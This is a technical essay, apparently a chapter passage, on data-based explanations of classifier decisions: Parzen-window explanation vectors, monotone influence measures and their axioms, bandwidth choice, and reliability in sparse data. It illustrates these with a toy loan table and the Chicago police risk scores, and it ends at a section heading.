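Dividing by σ² turns a distance into a rate of change per unit of each feature. A narrow window makes the probability change over a short distance, so the factor 1/σ² grows as σ shrinks. Away from a border between the classes, $p(1-p)$ eventually shrinks much faster than 1/σ² grows, and the vector approaches zero.

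Dividing the slope by $p(1-p)$ gives $(m_+-m_-)/\sigma^2$, the slope of the log odds, $\log(S_+/S_-)$. Bley and colleagues use a similar ratio to rewrite support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM's raw output is a weighted difference between the two classes' kernel sums, and it forms misleading peaks and troughs near the training data. Using the logarithm of the ratio instead removes these peaks and troughs without changing any predicted label. In their tests, this change alone improved explanations for every SVM they tried. A Parzen explanation would gain less from it, because its slope already points in the same direction as the slope of the log ratio and differs only in length.

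### Applicant B

With σ = 1, the weights at B (leaving out the constant) are as follows.

| Applicant | Decision | Squared distance from B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refused | 1 | 0.607 |
| B | refused | 0 | 1.000 |
| C | approved | 1 | 0.607 |
| D | approved | 4 | 0.135 |
| E | refused | 1 | 0.607 |
| F | approved | 2 | 0.368 |
| H | approved | 74 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |

The approved applicants' weights add up to 1.110 and the refused ones' to 2.213, so $p=1.110/3.323=0.334$. The stand-in would refuse B, as the lender did. The approved mean is at an income of 3.122 and 1.331 years in the job, and the refused mean is at 1.726 and 1.274. Their difference is (1.396, 0.057), and $p(1-p)$ is 0.222, so the explanation vector is

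$$0.222\times(1.396,\;0.057)=(0.311,\;0.013).$$

The estimated probability of approval rises at a rate of 0.311 per unit of income, about 24 times the rate per year in the job. Income therefore dominates the explanation, which is consistent with the hidden rule.

If the lender's records covered the area around B densely and evenly, the same window would give a probability of 0.309, a slope of 0.352 for income and a slope of zero for years in job. The estimates from the six nearby applicants are fairly close to these values.

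The 0.013 for years in job is an artefact of where those six lie. At C, which mirrors B on the other side of the threshold, the slope of the probability of approval is 0.311 for income but −0.013 for years in job. Leaving B's own record out of the calculation also reverses the sign, giving (0.405, −0.042). A user who did not know the rule might read a small positive entry as weak evidence that long service helps, but it would be safer to read it as zero.

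The vector also does not determine the lender's threshold. If we extend the slope in a straight line from B, the estimated probability reaches 0.5 at an income of 2.53, close to the actual threshold of 2.5. But a lender with a threshold of 2.1 or 2.9 would have made the same seven decisions, so B would have the same vector. The estimate is close only because the nearby applicants are arranged symmetrically around 2.5.

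### Flowers and digits

Baehrens and colleagues first tried the method on the Iris data, a standard collection of 150 flowers from three species, each described by the length and width of its petals and sepals (the outer leaves of the flower). After scaling these measurements, they trained a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 4 on 100 flowers to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, *setosa* and *virginica*. It misclassified four of the remaining 50 flowers. The stand-in fitted best at σ = 0.26, with an error of 3%.

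The vectors for *setosa* and *virginica* pointed towards *versicolor* from opposite sides, because *setosa* petals were too small for *versicolor* and *virginica* petals too large. Sepals mattered less. Flowers with the same label, "not *versicolor*", therefore received different explanations, which a single ranking of features for the whole table could not have provided.

The classifier gives all four scaled measurements the same weight when it computes distances, so petals stand out only because of where the labelled flowers lie. That is not an error for this classifier, since the stored flowers are part of its rule.

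The second experiment used 16 × 16 pixel images of handwritten digits, which gave 256 features per image. A support vector machine trained on 100 images to tell twos from eights misclassified 5% of 100 separate test images. The Parzen-window stand-in, with σ = 10.25, gave a different label from the support vector machine on 2% of the test images.

To make the vectors readable, the researchers moved each image along its vector in equal steps. Several twos gained the strokes they needed to become eights. One image labelled "two" was a dash included by mistake, but its vector still showed which parts to add and remove. Other images, particularly eights, never became the opposite digit, probably because some eights lay deep among other eights. The vectors were less pronounced for the test images than for the training images.

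The large bandwidth may be why the explanation vectors for the eights were so similar, mostly erasing much of the digit and adding something in the lower part. If pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as in the common version of this data set, no two images could be more than 32 apart, or about three bandwidths, and most pairs would be much closer. A large share of the 100 training images would then influence every explanation, and each vector would partly repeat the difference between an average two and an average eight.

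In both experiments, the researchers inspected the vectors and found them sensible, but did not measure whether the explanations were accurate. The error rates of 3% and 2% are based on labels, whereas the explanation is a slope. Two functions can agree on every label and have very different slopes. On the loan table, stand-ins with σ = 0.1 and σ = 1 both reproduce all seven decisions, but at B the first has a slope of practically zero and the second has a slope of 0.311 for income.

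Bley and colleagues used a test that does aim at accuracy. They removed features from an input in the order an explanation ranked them, filled the gaps with plausible values, and recorded how soon the classifier changed its answer. If an explanation has found the features that matter, the answer should change early. One method squared the slope of a support vector machine's output, an approach for which they cite Baehrens and colleagues, among others. It ranked last of the six methods on nine of the 11 data sets and first on one. This result does not show how well a Parzen explanation would do, because the slope came from the machine's raw score and squaring discards the sign. The test also requires query access to the classifier.

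### The width of the window

An appendix to the 2009 paper shows how strongly σ affects the result. Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine on an invented data set with two features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and a curved border between the classes. They then computed explanation vectors with three values of σ.

The narrowest window, σ = 0.00069, best reproduced the machine's labels. It gave useful vectors along the border and zero vectors inside each class. With σ = 0.1, points inside the classes also received vectors, which pointed towards the other class. With σ = 1, as wide as the whole data set, the vectors pointed in only two directions, and some pointed the wrong way.

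The researchers recommend the middle value as more useful in practice, although it is about 145 times the value that their own criterion selected. The two bandwidths measure different things. A zero vector inside a class correctly describes the classifier, because a tiny change there leaves the label the same. This is also true for B, since the lender's rule is a step at 2.5 and its exact slope at an income of 2 is zero. The 0.311 is the slope of a blurred version of the rule, and the blur allows B's explanation to reflect a threshold half a unit away. The right amount of blur depends on how far away a label change can be and still matter to the user, and counting matching labels cannot determine this.

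The same thing happens at B when σ varies.

| σ | Estimated probability of approval | Slope for income | Slope for years in job | Years in job relative to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.428 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.334 | 0.311 | 0.013 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.046 | 0.001 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 32% |

At σ = 10, H has enough weight to pull the approved mean towards long service, which raises the influence of years in job to about a third of income's. The stand-in would now also approve B, so it no longer matches the lender's decisions. If σ grows without limit, all the weights become equal and $m_+-m_-$ becomes the difference between the plain averages of the two groups, (3.08, 1.17). The explanation then points in the same direction for every applicant.

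The recommended criterion does not settle the choice of σ for the lender's seven applicants. If each applicant counts towards their own estimate, the stand-in reproduces all seven decisions at any σ up to about 4, because at small σ everyone gets their own label back. Leave-one-out validation, which the researchers used for the Iris data, avoids this by predicting each applicant from the other six. The stand-in then gets E and F wrong at every σ, and gets the other five right at any σ below about 1.14. Validation therefore rules out wide windows, but among narrow ones it cannot distinguish a σ that gives B a zero vector from one that gives a good explanation.

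One alternative is to choose σ to estimate the slope well. *Data-driven density derivative estimation, with applications to nonparametric clustering and bump hunting* (2012) proposes this for mean-shift clustering, where the directions of movement depend on the gradient of the density. The argument seems to carry over to explanations, though the slope of a class probability combines two density gradients, and a bandwidth that suits one may not suit both. Baehrens and colleagues also observe, for models they differentiated directly, that a nearby outlier disturbs the gradient more than the prediction. They suggest averaging the gradients over a small box around the point, which in effect widens the window again.

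The units of the features matter as much as σ does. If the table gave income in thousands instead of tens of thousands, C would lie 10 units from B, and σ = 1 would be far too narrow to reach any approved applicant. Changing the units of one feature has the same effect as giving that feature its own bandwidth. Baehrens and colleagues scaled the Iris measurements by their mean and variance, which makes the result independent of the original units but doesn't guarantee that equal distances affect the classifier's output equally.

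### When the slope is zero

The slope can also be zero at a sensible bandwidth. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a horizontal row, where the middle cluster has a different label from the other two. Only horizontal position affects the label. The probability of the middle cluster's label peaks at that cluster's centre, so the slope there is zero in every direction, and the explanation vector wrongly assigns no influence to either feature.

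The problem arises in a simple case where a lender offers subsidised loans and approves only middle incomes. Suppose three applicants earn 1, 2 and 3, all have one year in the job, and only the one who earns 2 gets the loan. At that applicant, $m_+$ is 2. The two refused applicants are equally distant, one on either side, so $m_-$ is also 2. The difference between $m_+$ and $m_-$ is therefore zero for any σ, even though changing the income to 1 or 3 leads to a refusal.

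The remedy that Baehrens and colleagues propose is to look at second derivatives, which measure how the slope itself changes. They collect these in a matrix called the Hessian and take its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the probability of the other class curves upwards most. For the Parzen estimate, the Hessian of the probability of approval has a compact form too. Where $m_+=m_-$, it is

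$$\nabla^2 p=p(1-p)\,\frac{V_+-V_-}{\sigma^4},$$

where $V_+$ and $V_-$ are the kernel-weighted covariance matrices of the approved and refused applicants, which describe how widely each group spreads around its mean. For the applicant who earns 2, with σ = 0.5, $p$ is 0.787, the approved group has no spread, and the refused group has a variance of 1 in income and 0 in years. The second derivative for income is therefore −2.68, and for years in job it is 0. In the sign convention of Baehrens and colleagues, the probability of refusal curves upwards along income, so income is the feature that matters.

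The Hessian does not give a feature's influence a positive or negative sign, and neither would be right for this applicant, since a rise or a fall in income would lead to refusal. The Iris data are similar because *versicolor* petals are between those of the other two species in size. A typical *versicolor* flower could therefore receive a short vector even though its petal size is what identifies it.

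This remedy fails in a flat region, where the classifier's output does not change over any distance the window can cover. All derivatives of a constant are zero, so second derivatives add nothing to first ones. A Gaussian window never makes the estimate exactly constant, but it comes close. When $m_+$ and $m_-$ differ, the full Hessian is

$$\nabla^2 p=\frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^4}\Bigl[V_+-V_-+(1-2p)(m_+-m_-)(m_+-m_-)^{\mathsf T}\Bigr],$$

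which has the same factor $p(1-p)$ in front as the slope. With σ = 0.1, that factor at B is about 2 × 10⁻²², the slope for income is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, and the second derivative is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Stretching such a vector to a standard length would produce a clear direction, from B towards C, but that direction would rest almost entirely on C, the nearest approved applicant.

More data would not remove the flatness. If the lender had refused a thousand more applicants who earn between 1.9 and 2.1, B would have plenty of neighbours, all with the same label, and $p(1-p)$ would be even smaller. H has a different problem, which is that it has hardly any neighbours.

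Baehrens and colleagues recommend a wider window for flat regions, which can pick up the coarse shape of the classifier at points that are "not so far from the borders". This works at B because σ = 1 reaches applicants on both sides of the threshold without reaching H. For points deep inside a class, the window has to be so wide that it also blurs everything else within its range. For future work, the researchers suggest methods based on the distance to the border, which they expect to need much more computation.

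## Which properties should such a measure have, and which measures have them?

Baehrens and colleagues judged their explanation vectors by whether the results made sense. For a model that predicts which chemicals cause mutations, they checked the vectors against established knowledge and found that nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had a positive influence. Sliwinski and colleagues instead listed properties that a measure should have and worked out which formulas have them, as Datta and colleagues had done for counterfactual influence. Sliwinski and colleagues' measure explains one point of interest at a time. Under its sign convention, which follows the point's current label, B's Parzen vector is (−0.311, −0.013).

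### The six axioms

1. Shift invariance: if every applicant earned 10,000 more and the decisions stayed the same, no influence would change.
2. Rotation and reflection faithfulness: if we rotate or reflect the whole cloud of data points, the influence vector rotates or reflects with it.
3. Continuity: a very small change in the data causes only a very small change in influence.
4. Flip invariance: swapping the two labels throughout the table changes nothing.
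5. Monotonicity: a new record that has the same label as the point of interest and a higher value of some feature must not lower that feature's influence. A new record with the higher value and the other label must not raise it.
6. Non-bias: if the point of interest keeps its label and a coin toss decides every other label, each feature's influence is zero on average.

Sliwinski and colleagues regard the first four axioms as basic and defend the last two at length. They illustrate monotonicity with the claim that a bank rejected a loan applicant for being old. Finding older applicants whom the bank also rejected should strengthen the claim, and finding older applicants whom it accepted should weaken it. Monotonicity makes sense only for ordered features, such as income, and not for features such as profession. They call non-bias absolutely necessary, because a measure without it favours some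 features even when the labels are unrelated to the data. They do not claim that any set of axioms is right for every purpose.

### The formula

According to their theorem, a measure satisfies all six axioms exactly when it has the form

$$\phi(x)=\sum_{y\neq x} s(x,y)\,\alpha(\lVert y-x\rVert)\,(y-x),$$

where $s(x,y)$ is 1 if $x$ and $y$ have the same label and −1 if they do not, and $\alpha$ is a non-negative weight that depends only on distance. These are the monotone influence measures (MIM). Each record pulls the vector towards itself if it shares the point's label and pushes it away otherwise.

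The proof builds up the table one record at a time.

1. A table with one record looks the same after any rotation about that record. Its influence vector must therefore survive every rotation unchanged, and only the zero vector does.
2. Adding a record $y$ can change the vector only along the line through $x$ and $y$. If the change had any other direction, we could rotate the table until some feature's influence fell although the new record had the same label and a higher value, which monotonicity forbids.
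3. With two records, shifts and rotations leave only the distance and the labels to determine the size of the change. Non-bias makes the pull of a matching label equal to the push of an opposite one, and flip invariance makes both the same for approvals and refusals.
4. With more records, take out $y$, and the full vector must lie on a line in the direction of $y$. Take out $z$ instead, and it must lie on a line in the direction of $z$. The two lines cross at one point, which is the sum in the formula. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ lie on one line, the proof moves them slightly apart and appeals to continuity.

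The last step needs at least two features, because with only one, all records lie on one line and cannot be moved off it. The theorem is false for a single feature. For example, the cube of a MIM satisfies all six axioms if the weight is continuous and bounded, but it is not a MIM.

Sliwinski and colleagues use the weight $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance, in their image experiment. At B it gives the following.

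| Applicant | Decision | Step from B | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refused | (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| C | approved | (1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| D | approved | (2, 0) | 0.25 | (−0.5, 0) |
| E | refused | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| F | approved | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| H | approved | (7, 5) | 0.014 | (−0.09, −0.07) |
| Total | | | | (−3.09, 0.43) |

Income has by far the larger influence, and its sign is right, since a higher income makes refusal less likely. The 0.43 for years in job is wrong, because it would mean that long service counts against B. It comes from E, an applicant the lender refused who has the same income as B and one more year in the job.

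### Pointing towards matching labels

The axioms do not determine α, so the researchers looked for a problem that MIM solves. Suppose we want the direction that points most nearly towards the records with B's label and away from the others. We can measure how well a direction agrees with a record by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the direction points straight at the record, 0 at a right angle and −1 when it points straight away. The MIM vector points in the direction with the largest weighted sum of these cosines, where records with the opposite label count negatively. If a record at distance $d$ has weight $\alpha_0(d)$ in that sum, then $\alpha(d)=\alpha_0(d)/d$.

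This helps in choosing a weight. A constant α makes distant records count more, $1/d$ makes all records count equally, and $1/d^2$ makes each count in proportion to $1/d$. The length of the vector is the largest sum any direction can reach, and Sliwinski and colleagues suggest reading it as confidence in the direction. At B it is 3.12, compared with a maximum of 4.32 if every record's contribution pointed the same way. The length also grows with the number of records, so the share of the maximum seems more useful than the length itself.

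### Why the Parzen vector fails two axioms

Sliwinski and colleagues report that the Parzen vector satisfies the first four axioms. However, their restatement of the vector violates one of these, flip invariance, because it follows the positive class and so changes sign when all the labels swap. The original definition satisfies flip invariance because it follows the point's own label.

Monotonicity fails even with one feature. In the researchers' example, the feature runs from 0 to 2, with three negative points on the left and two positive points on the right, one of which is the point of interest. Adding two more positive points slightly to its right should not reduce the feature's influence, but it does, because it flattens the estimated probability there. The same happens at C in the loan table. With σ = 1, income's influence on C's approval is 0.311. If the lender had approved two more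 applicants, each with an income of 3.5 and one year in the job, it would be 0.255. The average income gap between approved and refused neighbours would widen from 1.40 to 1.50, but the factor $p(1-p)$ would drop from 0.222 to 0.171.

I don't think this is clearly a defect. More approvals around C strengthen the evidence that higher earners get loans, and MIM rises accordingly, from 3.10 to 7.10. They also suggest that C is safely among the approved, where a small rise in income makes less difference. Monotonicity therefore suits a measure of the evidence for a direction, but not a measure of how fast the outcome changes.

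The failure of non-bias is harder to defend. Let $w(z)$ be the share of the total kernel weight at a place $z$ that belongs to B's own record. If coin tosses decide all the other labels, the expected probability of B's own label at $z$ is

$$w(z)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-w(z)\bigr)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12 w(z).$$

The expected slope is therefore half the slope of $w$. B's kernel is flat at its own centre, so near B the share changes only because the total weight changes, and the expected slope at B is

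$$-\frac{w}{2}\,\nabla\log\hat p(x),$$

where $\hat p$ is the density estimate. B's record always votes for refusal, and moving towards a denser area dilutes that vote.

At B, $w$ is 0.301 and the slope of the log density is (0.192, 0.293), so the bias is (−0.029, −0.044). The bias for income is about a tenth of the measured −0.311. The bias for years in job is more than three times the measured −0.013, so that entry is smaller in magnitude than random labels would produce on average.

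Sliwinski and colleagues note that non-bias fails on any table with at least two distinct points. They are right, because a point on the outer edge of the data always has its neighbours to one side. The derivation suggests that the failure occurs because B's own record counts towards its own estimate, whereas they attribute it to the Parzen vector leaving out neighbours with the same label. Without B's record, the expected probability is one half everywhere and the bias disappears, although the vector still leaves out those neighbours. Monotonicity still fails without B's record.

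Non-bias is also a weak guarantee, since it constrains only the average over many random labellings. With coin-toss labels, the MIM entry for years in job at B has a standard deviation of 1.12, so the 0.43 in the table is well within the noise.

### If the lender refuses everyone

Suppose the lender refuses all seven applicants. The decision then depends on no feature, so each feature should have zero influence. The Parzen vector is zero because the estimated probability of refusal is 1 everywhere, and counterfactual influence is also zero. But MIM with weight $1/d^2$ gives B an influence of 1.09 for income and 1.57 for years in job.

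The cause is easiest to see with a Gaussian weight. Let $S$ be the total kernel weight at $x$, $p$ the share of it with the point's own label, $m$ the weighted mean of all the records, and $m_{\text{same}}$ and $m_{\text{other}}$ the means for each label. Then

$$\phi(x)=S\,\bigl[\,2p(1-p)(m_{\text{same}}-m_{\text{other}})+(2p-1)(m-x)\,\bigr].$$

The part with $p(1-p)$ has the same direction as the Parzen vector. The part with $m-x$ points towards the bulk of the data, and it is the only part left when everyone has the same label. At B in the original table with σ = 1, the first part contributes −0.08 to the influence of years in job and the second contributes 0.32, so the second part determines the sign.

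MIM's value of 1.57 would mislead an applicant who read it as the influence of years in job, even though the table cannot prove that the lender refuses everyone. Someone might get a loan in a region without records, and B would then be surest of a refusal near the other refused applicants, but this describes where refusals are known to occur. The Parzen vector gives the right answer here because it ignores equal labels, which was the complaint against it.

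No choice of α avoids the problem, because in a table of two refused applicants MIM is $\alpha(d)(y-x)$, which is zero at every distance only if α is zero everywhere. So with two or more features, any measure that satisfies the six axioms and gives a constant classifier no influence must be zero for every table.

Dropping one axiom is enough to avoid this result. If we drop non-bias, we can add up only the pushes from records with the other label. This sum is zero when everyone has the same label, and at B, with weight $1/d^2$, it is (−2.09, −0.57). If we drop monotonicity, we can use the Parzen vector without the point's own record. All the measures in the table below satisfy shift invariance, rotation faithfulness and flip invariance, as long as the Parzen slope follows the point's own label.

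| Measure | Continuity | Monotonicity | Non-bias | Zero for a constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM, Gaussian weight | yes | yes | yes | no |
| MIM, weight $1/d^2$ | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pushes from the other label only, Gaussian weight | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Parzen vector | yes | no | no | yes |
| Parzen vector without the point's own record | yes | no | yes | yes |

I would give up monotonicity or non-bias before accepting influence in a classifier that ignores its input.

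### Distances and units

Rotation faithfulness treats all directions in the input space alike, which is natural for positions on a map. But rotating the loan table by 45 degrees produces a feature that adds income to years in job, and the result depends on their units. If the table gave income in thousands, MIM at B would be (−0.36, 0.99), and years in job would rank first. The theorem takes the distances as given, so it doesn't help in choosing the units.

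The weight $1/d^2$ makes the measure discontinuous, although the theorem allows any non-negative α. A record at distance $d$ contributes a vector of length $d\,\alpha(d)$, and continuity requires this length to shrink to zero as the record approaches the point of interest. With $1/d^2$ the length is $1/d$, which grows without limit. Suppose the lender had refused one more applicant, with an income of 2.01 and one year in the job. That record would add 100 to B's influence for income, changing it from −3.09 to 96.91. At an income of 1.99, it would subtract 100. Any bounded, continuous weight, such as a Gaussian, avoids this problem.

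### Other sets of axioms

Axioms also conflict for other kinds of explanation. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) studies sets of feature values that are sufficient for a label. A set is sufficient if no record in the sample has those values and a different label. In the loan table, an income of 2 is a sufficient reason for B's refusal, because the lender refused both applicants with that income. Six years in the job is a sufficient reason for H's approval, because nobody else has been in a job that long. An applicant with an income of 2 and six years in the job would have sufficient reasons for both decisions.

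Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method using only a sample can always find a sufficient reason among the input's own values while also leaving out every value the sample shows to be unnecessary and avoiding contradictions between reasons. In a data set of 101 zoo animals, giving milk is enough to explain why an antelope is a mammal, but one method that rules out contradictions needed 14 of the 16 features. Amgoud and colleagues also use "monotonicity" in a different sense, to mean that an explanation stays valid when the sample grows. When every label is the same, the empty set is a sufficient reason, so under this approach no feature matters.

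The later paper *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) derives a measure from four axioms and shows that it gives zero influence to features that never change the output. Its version of monotonicity compares a feature's effects in two models, not the records in two tables. A constant classifier causes no problem for this measure, but computing it requires the model's outputs on altered inputs, so someone who has only a table of records cannot use it.

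### The Chicago police scores

Sliwinski and colleagues applied MIM to risk scores from the Chicago Police Department's *Strategic Subject List*, which covers arrests from August 2012 to July 2016. The list scores people from 0 to 500 for their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The researchers used the eight official inputs and six other attributes, including race and sex. Because the scores are numbers, the researchers replaced the sign $s(x,y)$ with the difference between the two people's scores.

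On more than 8,000 randomly chosen people, MIM and a similarly adjusted Parzen measure had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.94. The two vectors therefore usually point in nearly the same direction, but this is weak evidence that the measures agree on any one feature. For a person with a score of 448, one of the two published examples, a vector that gave race no influence but otherwise matched MIM would still have a similarity of 0.99 to it. Agreement also does not show that either measure is accurate, since both use the same table.

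Race received an influence of 25.05 for that person and 38.55 for the other, who scored 346. The year of last contact with the police, which the algorithm did not use directly either, received 46.2 and 45.32. A feature that the algorithm does not use can receive influence because it is correlated with one that it does use. For example, if the loan table had a second column that copied income, B would differ from each other applicant by the same amount in both columns, so both would get the same influence. A column that follows income less closely would still get some influence, even if the lender never used it.

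Methods with access to the model can share credit in the same way. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Shapley values that respect correlations in the data also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, while values that break the correlations gave it none. The researchers point out that values that respect correlations can help detect a model that relies on a sensitive feature through its correlates, so race's influence in Chicago could be a useful warning.

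Conversely, *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains that a model may use a feature unrelated to the outcome to remove noise from another feature. For example, a lender might subtract one-off bonuses from reported income. If bonuses are unrelated to regular pay, approved and refused applicants will have the same average bonus, so comparing those averages would not show that the rule uses bonuses.

Correlation is probably not the whole explanation for race in Chicago. With score differences in place of signs, the formula becomes

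$$\phi(x)=W\,\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(y,c)+(m-x)(\bar c-c_x)\bigr],$$

where $W$ is the total weight, $c_x$ the person's own score, and $m$ and $\bar c$ the weighted averages of the other people's features and scores. The covariance reflects association between a feature and the score. The product $(m-x)(\bar c-c_x)$ depends only on how far the person is from the average. Sliwinski and colleagues set race to 1 for anyone of the same race as the point of interest and to 0 for everyone else, so for race $m-x$ can never be positive. Anyone whose score is above the weighted average therefore gets a positive contribution for race, even if race and score are unrelated.

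The published figures suggest that this part is large. For the person with a score of 448, the five features with a value of 1, which include race, gang affiliation and having been shot, all have an influence between 22.97 and 26.97. Five arrests for violent offences have an influence of 133.28, or 26.66 per arrest. Such different features are unlikely to have almost the same association with the score. An analysis of the algorithm, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, also found that gang membership had only a small predictive effect. The study does not give the formula for its adjusted Parzen measure, so it is unclear whether that measure has the same problem.

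The list of inputs may also be incomplete. View From the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* cites a report by the newspaper South Side Weekly that a second step adjusted people's scores according to their associates, including the records of people arrested with them. None of the 14 attributes describes associates. If race is correlated with the associates' records, their influence would be attributed to race too.

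## Why do window-based explanations fail where data are sparse?

H earns 9, has six years in the job and got the loan. The lender looks only at income, so a sound explanation should give income a positive influence on H's approval and give years in the job no influence. An explanation that considers only very small changes may also give both zero influence, since H's income is 6.5 above the threshold.

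### What the measures return for H

With σ = 1 and H's own record included, the Parzen vector at H is about (5 × 10⁻¹⁴, 3 × 10⁻¹⁴), which is effectively zero. H's own record has a kernel weight of 1, while the weights of the other six applicants total 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so the estimate at H depends almost entirely on H's own label.

Leaving H's record out gives the other applicants the following shares of the total weight.

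| Applicant | Decision | Distance from H | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | approved | 7.07 | 72.9% |
| F | approved | 7.21 | 26.8% |
| C | approved | 7.81 | 0.3% |
| E | refused | 8.06 | 0.04% |
| B | refused | 8.60 | 0.0004% |
| A | refused | 9.43 | less than 0.000001% |

The vector is now (0.0007, −0.0003). The income entry has the right sign but is less than 1/400 of B's 0.311. The entry for years in job should be zero, but its magnitude is 42% of the income entry's. A chart of each feature's share of the total influence would show 29% for years in job and would not show how short the vector is.

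The entry for years in the job is negative because of E. The Parzen vector points from the average refused applicant to the average approved one, and E has 99% of the weight among the refused applicants. E has two years in the job, while the weighted average for the approved applicants is 1.27, which makes long service seem to count against H. If E were removed, B would represent the refused applicants. B has one year in the job, so the entry would turn positive. The entry for income would also shrink by a factor of about 90. A single applicant whose income is 7 below H's therefore determines the sign of the entry for years in the job and most of the size of the entry for income.

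MIM with weight $1/d^2$ does worse. For H's approval it gives (−0.022, −0.074), so a higher income appears to make approval less likely, and years in job appear to matter more than three times as much as income. All six applicants lie in roughly the same direction from H. The three approved applicants pull the vector towards themselves and the three refused ones push it away, so these effects nearly cancel. The approved applicants are slightly closer, which leaves a small pull towards lower income and fewer years in job.

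The sign of this remainder depends on how many applicants of each kind the cluster contains. If the lender had refused one more applicant, with an income of 1 and two years in the job, H's vector would change to (0.078, −0.024). But the problem can be detected from the length of the MIM vector. At H it is 10% of what it would be if every contribution pointed the same way, compared with 72% at B.

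Counterfactual influence also has nothing to offer here, because H has no matching pairs.

### How many records a window holds

The Parzen estimate of a class probability is a weighted average of labels, which statisticians call the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Regression* (2020) describes it as a ratio whose numerator and denominator are each proportional to a Parzen density estimate, which matches the earlier formula for $p(x)$. Statistical results about this estimator therefore apply directly to the explanation vector.

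Let $f(x)$ be the true density of applicants at $x$. The expected number of records in a small region around $x$ is about $n f(x)$ times the region's volume. A window's volume is proportional to $\sigma^d$, so the window holds about $n\sigma^d f(x)$ records, up to a constant factor. *Asymptotic properties*, from an online textbook on kernel methods, treats a more general form of $n\sigma^d$, which allows windows of any shape, as an effective sample size.

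If $w_i$ is record $i$'s share of the total weight and each label varies independently with variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the weighted average is $\tau^2\sum w_i^2$. For a Gaussian window in an area of roughly even density, this becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}\,p(x)\approx\frac{\tau^2}{n\,f(x)\,(4\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}.$$

With two features, $4\pi\sigma^2$ is the area of a circle with radius 2σ, so the denominator is the number of records we expect within two bandwidths of the point of interest. At B, with σ = 1, it is 6.6 when we estimate the density from the window. The table has six applicants within that distance, counting B, with D exactly on the edge.

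The variance of the estimated class probability is therefore proportional to $1/f(x)$, so halving the density doubles it. The variance of the density estimate instead increases with the density, as *Asymptotic properties* points out. In a sparse region, the estimated density is therefore reliably low, but the estimated share of approvals is unreliable.

The explanation vector is a slope, which is harder to estimate than a probability. Differentiating the weights multiplies record $i$'s contribution by its distance from the window's weighted mean, divided by σ². The same assumptions then give

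$$\operatorname{Var}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\operatorname{Var}\,p(x).$$

With two features, halving σ multiplies the variance of the probability by four and the variance of the slope by sixteen. *Gamma kernel estimation of multivariate density and its derivative* (2014), which uses a different kernel suited to quantities that cannot be negative, finds a similar extra term in the variance of a density's slope. The term is in $1/b$, where the smoothing parameter $b$ corresponds roughly to σ².

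### Variation without noisy labels

Textbook variance formulas usually assume noisy labels, meaning that two identical applicants could receive different decisions. The lender's rule is deterministic, so if we collected decisions on the same seven applicants again, we would get the same table and the same explanation. The variance in the textbook sense is therefore zero.

The variation comes from which applicants happened to apply. Another seven applicants would lie in different places, so the same rule would produce different averages. The formula still works as an approximation if $\tau^2$ is the spread of labels within the window, roughly the average squared difference between those labels and $p(x)$. This spread is close to zero when the whole window lies on one side of the threshold, and at most about 0.25 when the threshold cuts through the middle.

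At B, where the threshold is half a bandwidth away, $\tau^2$ is about 0.19. If applicants fell at random around B at the density estimated with the window, about 0.53 per unit of area, the entry for years in job would have a standard deviation of 0.12 from one table to the next. The measured entry of 0.013 is far too small to distinguish from chance. With a quarter of that density, the standard deviation would double to 0.24, two thirds of the 0.352 that dense, evenly spread records would give for income. Years in job could then easily rank above income by chance.

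### Neighbours on one side

Sparse regions often lie at the edge of the data, where most neighbours are on the same side of the point of interest. This causes an error that more data cannot remove unless the window also narrows. If $q$ is the true probability of approval and varies smoothly, the standard approximation to the bias is

$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac12\,\Delta q+\nabla q\cdot\frac{\nabla f}{f}\right),$$

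where $\Delta q$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $q$. *Nonparametric Regression under Cluster Sampling* (2024) derives a bias of the same order, σ², for records that come in related groups, as loan applications from the same branch might.

The second term contains the relative slope of the density, $\nabla f/f$, which is the slope divided by the density. For data that follow a bell curve, this ratio grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. Far out in the tail, the density changes slowly in absolute terms but quickly relative to its small value.

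Suppose the window is a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ and the density changes at a constant relative rate $a$, so that it is proportional to $e^{a\cdot x}$. Multiplying the kernel by this density gives another Gaussian of the same width, centred at $x+\sigma^2a$ instead of $x$. The estimate at $x$ therefore equals the one that evenly spread data would give at $x+\sigma^2a$, and its slope is correct for an applicant at that point rather than for the applicant at $x$.

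For example, suppose the number of applicants halves with every unit of income. With σ = 1, the window's effective centre is then 0.69 below the applicant's income. An applicant who earns 3 is safely approved, but the window is effectively centred on 2.31 and gives an approval probability of 0.42, so the stand-in predicts a refusal. More data would not change this figure if σ stayed at 1. If applicants were spread evenly across incomes, the estimated probability would be 0.69.

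Low density alone does not produce this bias. If applicants were scattered thinly but evenly over a wide range of incomes, the estimate would be noisy but not biased in either direction.

### Where the formulas stop

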